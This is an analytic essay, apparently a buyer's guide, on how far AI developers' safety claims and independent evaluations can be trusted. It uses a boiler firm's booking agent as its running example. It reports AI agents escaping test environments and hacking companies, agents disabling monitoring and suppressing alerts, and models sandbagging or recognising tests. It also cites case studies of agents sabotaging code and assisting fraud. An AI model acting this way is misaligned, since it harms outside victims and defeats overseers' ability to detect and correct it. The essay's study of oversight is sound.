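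| Who bears the harm? | The customer, and sometimes the people in its records. | Often outsiders, such as a household or another company. |
| What does the contract pay? | No set sum for a lost file. | Whatever the customer's own contract provides. A system card promises no payment. |

Storage does badly on several of these questions. The boiler firm would probably not notice a lost file for years, Amazon would owe it nothing specific for the loss, and the data losses in the Gulf came from a cause that the eleven nines figure doesn't cover. AI claims even have one advantage over storage claims in that outsiders can test them more easily, since anyone with an account can send hostile messages to the public version of a model and see how it responds.

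Adversaries make the biggest difference to the arithmetic. Disk failures don't depend on what the disks store, so a customer can use an average failure rate to estimate roughly what to expect. An attacker, however, can try one message after another until something works. Suppose a developer sends its model 10,000 different hostile messages and the model handles all of them correctly. By the rule of three, the failure rate for messages of that kind is below 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were just below that, an attacker who tried 1,000 such messages would have about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰). The attacker could then post the successful message online, and others could use it until the developer fixed the fault, even though the average failure rate was low.

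The calculation also assumes that attackers will send messages similar to the ones in the test. A developer can sample known attacks, but not ones that have yet to be invented. Amazon cannot sample future wars either, but it does have a clear criterion for whether a file has survived.

### Why safety tests mislead

Anthropic has explained why its own test results deserve caution. On 13 November 2026 it published a research paper on the weaknesses of safety tests, which AI developers call evaluations, or evals. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the new model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Anthropic added that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

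This is close to an admission against interest, since Anthropic uses such tests to support its own claims. But Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) had already said that many tests were limited as indicators of a model's abilities or safety. The admission also partly serves Anthropic's interest, because a company that wants buyers to think it careful gains something by pointing out what is wrong with everyone's tests.

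A test may measure the wrong thing. Developers often report how many harmful requests a model refuses. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly, but it would fail a person in crisis who needed to be directed to human help. The boiler firm's agent would never reveal an address if it answered no messages, but it would never book a visit either. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

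Many tests also consist of single messages, while people who want something harmful from a model may work up to it gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent until one reads the whole conversation. A thief could approach the boiler firm's agent in much the same way, starting with a question about a repair.

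Anthropic therefore has one model play the user in a simulated conversation and fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. The results are hard to compare with those of single-message tests. If each reply has an independent 1 per cent chance of being inappropriate, about 18 per cent of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one inappropriate reply. Two developers with equally safe models could report failure rates of 1 per cent from single-message tests and 18 per cent from 20-reply conversations.

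A model can also score well for reasons other than good behaviour. It may recognise the test questions from its training data, or it may have found a shortcut to a passing grade. Small design choices also affect the score, such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options.

The grader may also make mistakes. Developers increasingly use AI models to grade the answers, and Anthropic cautions that such a grader might pass an answer that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, a test that flags none in 10,000 messages supports an upper bound of 6 harmful answers in 10,000 rather than 3.

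Even a sound test can make one model look safer than another by chance. Suppose the old model fails 30 questions out of 1,000 and the new one fails 22. A 27% drop in failures would look impressive in an announcement, but if the two models were equally safe, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about a quarter of the time. Anthropic asks developers to report this uncertainty so that readers can tell a real improvement from chance.

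Models may notice that they are being tested, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and acknowledged that this may happen more often than researchers can detect. Volkswagen's cars did the same, but its engineers had written the software to recognise the test. An AI developer may not intend this and may not know what its model has picked up on. A passed test is then weaker evidence even if the developer is honest.

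Anthropic also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. A model that scores badly on a hacking test may be bad at hacking, or it may be hiding its ability.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish test results for dangerous abilities, and that these results often seem strong, but that the companies usually don't explain why the results indicate safety. Readers can check whether a developer says what score would have led it to call its model unsafe. If it doesn't, they can't tell whether any result could have changed its conclusion.

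### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when a group of AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) summarises the state's later complaint, which says that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). It later emerged that the agents had also breached a second company.

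Before the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during its own tests. Anthropic had also been running the models without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

The boiler firm uses a public version with the safeguards on, so neither developer's breaches show that the safeguards on the firm's agent are bad. The breaches are much better evidence about how the developers run their tests. Both developers relied on barriers that failed, and the system that should have warned OpenAI's staff did not. These failures of competence make it reasonable to doubt either developer's assurance that it would notice if something went wrong.

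Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations developers publish may not have reflected how they actually used the models. Buyers read a system card as a description of the product, but the company may run the same model internally with fewer restrictions. Chan did not tie his criticism to a specific case. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he said. Buyers can still learn something from what a developer admits, even if they don't trust it completely.

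OpenAI's admission would be stronger evidence of honesty if the attack had not already been public. Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent before OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July, so keeping quiet would have been risky. But OpenAI also published a technical report showing that its monitoring had failed, and commissioned a second report from outsiders. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have published less.

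Anthropic's account of its breaches shows that a company can be more reliable about events than about their causes. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said the breaches were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that its models had the wrong goals. It later retreated from this explanation, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The owner of the boiler firm has little reason to doubt that Claude broke into three companies, because Anthropic is unlikely to have invented that. Anthropic's preferred explanation deserved less confidence, because it did the least damage to the company's product.

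The number of incidents is hard to interpret. California says that OpenAI told its attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. The count leaves out any incident that OpenAI missed, and its monitoring failed to flag the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A low count is not very reassuring if agents can disable the monitoring used to detect incidents.

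A company can also present its evidence fairly and still argue badly from it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no issues with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence. But the reviewers thought the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before taking it over completely. The owner who trusts Anthropic's honesty would still have reason to want someone else to check its argument.

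Some disclosures are not prompted by a breach. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as agents. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, and some of the work took place under its fellowship programme. The case studies give a firm whose agent can issue refunds a reason to check whether the agent would help with fraud, but they do not show how often to expect this.

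### What pauses and promises reveal

Both companies stopped some of their work after the breaches. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for several weeks while it built a new monitor. Most of this training had resumed by the time the company wrote, but some was still on hold until staff could review it. Gioino reports that OpenAI paused training in September, for the second time in three months, after another agent escaped.

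Companies in a race lose time to competitors when they pause, so the pauses are stronger evidence than a statement that safety comes first. They would be stronger still if they had come before the breaches, because once the public, several regulators and the victims are watching, even a company that cares only about its legal position has good reason to pause.

A developer would reveal more by shelving a finished model because of a fault that only its own tests had found, since it would be giving up sales before anyone outside knew of the fault. It might still be acting purely out of self-interest if customers would have noticed the fault soon after they began using the model. That would be fairly good news for buyers, because it would mean that the developer's concern for its reputation was protecting them from faults of that kind.

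The pauses count in Anthropic's favour, but its removal of the pledge to pause counts against it. Mowshowitz says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He argues that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", because Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time. But he thinks the company generally cares about safety and will mostly do what it believes is right, so anyone reading the policy must again trust Anthropic's judgement.

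Anthropic made the change publicly, which companies trying to deceive people don't usually do. It may also have had good reasons to believe that pausing alone would achieve little while its rivals continued. But the pledge mattered only when Anthropic would otherwise have preferred to continue, and Anthropic withdrew it before any buyer could see it tested in that situation. A long record of keeping promises that required no sacrifice would not have helped anyone predict this. If a company keeps every easy promise but only one in five hard ones, its record will look excellent until the first hard one falls due.

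A promise is more reliable if someone else can enforce it. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with the company that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. OpenAI cannot remove that requirement by revising a policy. However, the agreement did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and a company can have the committee it promised and still run a bad test.

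### Safety statements in court

Since the summer of 2026, American states have begun to treat AI safety statements as possible deception of consumers, much as the FTC treated Zoom's statements about encryption. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. His claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and he seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

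On 3 August the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face breach, saying that OpenAI had let an experimental model loose "without reasonable controls or oversight". On 14 October, six of them (from Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, Arkansas, Idaho and Montana) sued OpenAI, as did the Attorneys General of Arizona and West Virginia. Each sued in their own state's courts.

Eight states suing OpenAI allege that it sold ChatGPT to the public as a safe product, although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They also accuse it of misleading users about how adequate its safety testing was (Outlook India, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*). If a court agreed that OpenAI had misled users about its testing, a developer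 could be liable for what it says about its tests as well as for what its product does. The states want penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices, and Arkansas also wants limits on advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards (TheWrap, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

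California's suit, which Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November, deals more directly with how OpenAI tests its models. Bonta's office says that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, in the words of The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If OpenAI missed the signs, it was careless and its assurance was an honest mistake, but if it noticed them and kept giving the assurance, it deceived people.

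Bonta leans toward the second reading. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous. He also claims the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a community.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published, the organisations it had notified and the safeguards it had strengthened. If other developers have the same problem, OpenAI may be no worse than its rivals, but that doesn't show its statements were true. The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking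 a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke California's law or on the other states' allegations, so a buyer should not treat the nine or ten lawsuits as findings. The lawsuits are also not independent, since the attorneys general read the same news and several had signed the same letter.

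The suits could still change how far a developer's claims can be trusted. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profit it made from the alleged misconduct, which would reduce the gain from cheating and so make reputation a more effective restraint.

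The law professor Daniel Ho told Detrow and Myrow that a lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side has to hand over relevant documents during discovery. But the case could settle first, as Zoom's did, and buyers would then learn much less.

Using the law in this way could discourage companies from disclosing problems. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its figure for lost control and its report that agents had disabled monitoring. Other developers will have noticed, and a cautious lawyer might now advise them to publish fewer failures or to describe their testing in words too vague to be false. Courts could reduce this risk by punishing false assurances heavily and being more lenient with companies that admit problems promptly, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

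### The case for some trust, and the case against

One reason to believe AI developers at least some of the time is that they have a lot to lose. OpenAI is preparing to list its shares on the stock market, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, so it has a large future profit at stake. Its products also have so many users that common faults soon become public. The developer knows that if an AI agent often booked the wrong day, thousands of firms would complain within a week.

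Developers have also done things that cost them money. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed reasons to doubt the company, including the abandoned pledge, the letter to Congress, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which included the company's delay in releasing Mythos, its very aggressive filtering of biology questions, and its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps had a substantial cost, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Some of Calvin's other complaints are about how fast Anthropic is growing, which makes its promises more important but not less truthful.

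The argument against relying on these incentives is that they are weakest for the claims a buyer most needs to trust. A household whose address the agent leaks is not the developer's customer, and Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test. California also alleges that an OpenAI agent obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and the people whose data those sites hold have even less influence over OpenAI. A developer in a race gains a lot by releasing a model early, while the harm from a weak safeguard may fall on strangers years later, and perhaps nobody will trace it to that safeguard.

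The developers' good faith does not solve this problem. Anthropic can sincerely believe its model is safe and still be wrong, because the model recognised the tests or because a setting had turned off the filters for 50,000 people. Most of the developers' worst failures in 2026 were reported by the developers themselves or by the victims. Most of them look like failures to notice what the systems were doing, and more honest companies would not necessarily have noticed sooner.

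The record therefore supports believing developers when they report their own failures, and placing a fair amount of trust in their claims about faults that many customers would see. It supports much less confidence in a developer's claim that no harmful behaviour has occurred, because the developer may not have been able to detect it. A promise to stop if things become dangerous deserves the least confidence, unless someone other than the developer can enforce it. The boiler firm's owner can reasonably believe that the agent is good at booking visits. But the owner has reason to want another opinion before believing that it will withstand a determined thief, from someone who has tried to attack it as a thief would and whom the developer could not stop from publishing the result.

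## Judging an independent evaluation of an AI developer

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator is supposed to have access close to an employee's, though critics say OpenAI's evaluators do not. The owner of the boiler firm will never read a training log, so these evaluators' reports may be the best evidence available on how the two developers manage risk. The quality of that evidence depends on the terms on which the evaluators work.

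### What to ask about an evaluator

The owner should find out who chose the evaluator and who paid it, what it could see, how long it had, who decided what it could publish, and whether its conclusion covers the model the firm uses.

Auditors in Gujarat became far more truthful once factories stopped choosing and paying them, so it matters who chooses and pays an AI developer's evaluator. METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, does well on payment. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is funded by donations and accepts no compensation from developers, although they give it access to their models and free use of them. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could therefore afford to offend a developer, but the developer could respond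 by withdrawing access to its models.

An evaluator that can only send messages to a model may find that the model reveals addresses, but could not have found that Anthropic's filters were off for 50,000 contractors, because that fault was in the company's settings.

Time matters too, because a short visit can leave evaluators with an incomplete record. Reuters reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

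A favourable report is weak evidence if the developer could have blocked the publication of an unfavourable one. The same problem arises when a vendor chooses which of its own test results to release.

The owner is most likely to forget the last question, because a report on a well-known developer seems relevant to everything the developer sells. Many 2026 evaluations cover catastrophic risks or models that only the developer's staff can use, but the owner wants to know whether an agent will obey an instruction hidden in a customer's message.

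### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a scale of how much confidence an audit can support. It uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. In an audit of a frontier developer, outsiders would use non-public information to verify the company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues do not think that publishing more information would be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

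They want auditors to examine the whole company, since an accurate finding about one part of it can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might find the public product well controlled and never look at a riskier model that the staff use. The developer might relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company could also guard its public product well but leave its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) easier to steal. A thief could then run the model without any filters. An audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in an internal test with the safeguards off.

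The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
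| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Sloppiness; selective use of test results | Faults in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
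| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separate audit teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself. It repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get, a check that regulators failed to make on Volkswagen's cars. But it still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it.

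AAL-3 drops most of that assumption and requires the auditor's pay to come from outside the company. Even so, Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for cases where each side would expect the other to cheat, such as checking that the United States and China were both keeping an AI safety agreement.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought the higher levels might become possible during 2027 if people invested heavily in the methods soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

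A high level means that the auditor is confident in the conclusion, not that the company is safe. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards were terrible. The levels also rank auditors by what they see and do, but a buyer calculating a likelihood ratio needs to know how often auditors at each level catch a false claim. AAL-2 auditors can reasonably be expected to catch more false claims than AAL-1 auditors, but the scale does not quantify the difference.

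The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI developers and would benefit if developers had to be audited. That interest is a reason to be careful with the paper's recommendation for more auditors, but much less of a reason to doubt its account of what existing evaluations lack, because that account is unflattering to these organisations.

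They found that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Developers that offered more access did so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw. These developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Most assessments examined a system at a single point in time, and the developer could update it the following week without letting the evaluator back in. Evaluators concentrated on models and seldom looked at a company's safety culture or how it made decisions. Participation was voluntary, and only a few developers took part. Evaluators depended on those developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

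One of the better independent evaluations was METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of the company's models sabotaging its work. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read the unredacted report and a critical draft review by an Anthropic team, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the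 evaluators work.

According to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic said that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. These denials are narrower than they appear, because a company can influence a report a good deal without approving all of it.

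Anthropic announced its terms a week later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

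METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

Anthropic offers these terms only at the highest of three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator to have reached it. Reuters reports that evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Both METR and SecureBio could accurately call themselves independent evaluators of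 Anthropic, but a favourable report from SecureBio would be much weaker evidence, because Anthropic could have stopped an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader access and publication rights after the current review.

METR's arrangement is good on most of the questions. Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it, and METR has extensive access and can publish its conclusions. The arrangement seems to meet the AAL-2 standard and in places exceed it, but it falls short of AAL-3, which would let an auditor examine anything, including the model architecture. The ban on customer data may also prevent METR from checking how agents treat real customers' messages, which is the check the boiler firm would most want.

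Critics question whether six people are enough. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replies that big banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures that have been examined for decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with their reading, and calls the likely result "sampling error dressed up as assurance" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

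Krell is right about rare faults. Common faults are easier to find, provided that METR chooses what to read and Anthropic cannot predict the choice. If 5 per cent of a company's incident reports show a fault, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and six people can read 60 reports. They would almost certainly miss a fault that appears in one report out of 10,000.

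### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements differ so much that they should not be treated as a single independent evaluation. The table summarises them from the companies' texts, most of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

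| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR had proposed; the terms of a second, broader study are not yet agreed |
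| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is an example of a well-defined evaluation. Apollo will test four claims, any of which could turn out to be false: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the models' reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

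Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz says it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to assess a company that might buy it. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much reason to believe they are safe.

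Most of the criticism concerns a promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. Mowshowitz says that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

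The limits on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees may matter more than they seem to. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 employees know about a serious problem. An evaluator that interviewed 30 employees chosen at random would have about a 46 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 20. If the company chose the 30, the chance could be zero, even if it chose in good faith the people whose work seemed most relevant. If all 1,000 could contact the evaluator in private, the evaluator would learn of the problem as long as one of the 20 decided to report it.

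Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers should look for these refusals in Apollo's reports. A refusal could be innocent, for example if the employee was mistaken, but a report with several refusals would deserve less confidence.

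Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Former employees may have a grievance, but they also know what an employee can see. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why anyone was still bargaining after Altman's promise.

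OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI is giving the assessors some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. That is considerably more than most evaluators had in January, and OpenAI was not legally required to offer it. Mowshowitz, one of the critics, calls the four partners credible and welcomes the work. But the access is not what Altman promised, and a buyer should judge these evaluations by the agreements OpenAI signed.

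Transluce has six weeks, which is closer to the length of an AAL-1 audit, while Apollo has four months and access to training records, which is closer to AAL-2. Neither will examine the whole company. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on its models during training and internal use, so the boiler firm could not learn from even four excellent reports whether a thief could trick its agent.

### What METR thought of Anthropic's evidence

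METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what a buyer can learn from a good evaluator. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) published its assessment of that argument in May, after seeing material that Anthropic had not made public. It could also draw on its earlier review of another report. For that review, METR had read five passages missing from the report's public version, seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

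METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, and had found in its own research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but it favoured Anthropic's conclusion, and a reader of the public report could not have caught it. METR also wrote an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

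METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. The tests seem the better reason, because a company that had automated its research might prefer not to announce it.

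METR's review is more useful to a buyer than a simple endorsement would have been. Because METR was willing to call the report's argument inadequate, its agreement with the conclusion means more. The review also helps readers judge Anthropic's next report, whose conclusion could be right for reasons the report does not give.

Anthropic's next report came in August. METR read both the public version and a private one, and published its view on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

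In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody had published a false number, but without an evaluator who had read both versions, the public would have pictured a figure comfortably below 2.

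### What developers keep back, and why

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after working with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing employees. Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found that the models had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

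METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said this study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it is not a fair test of the terms announced in October.

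Developers have other reasons for secrecy. Some safety information, such as a description of a gap in a filter, would help people who want to misuse a model. Evaluators may also be less secure than the companies they visit. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its public systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An AI company preparing to sell shares can reasonably worry about outsiders holding its confidential information.

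But the same reasons can be used to withhold information that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. Information that a developer regards as valuable intellectual property, such as how much its own models speed up its research, may be exactly what a reader needs to judge the risk. OpenAI's rule against redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable helps only if somebody who has seen the information can object. METR has that right at Anthropic. In the November study, METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

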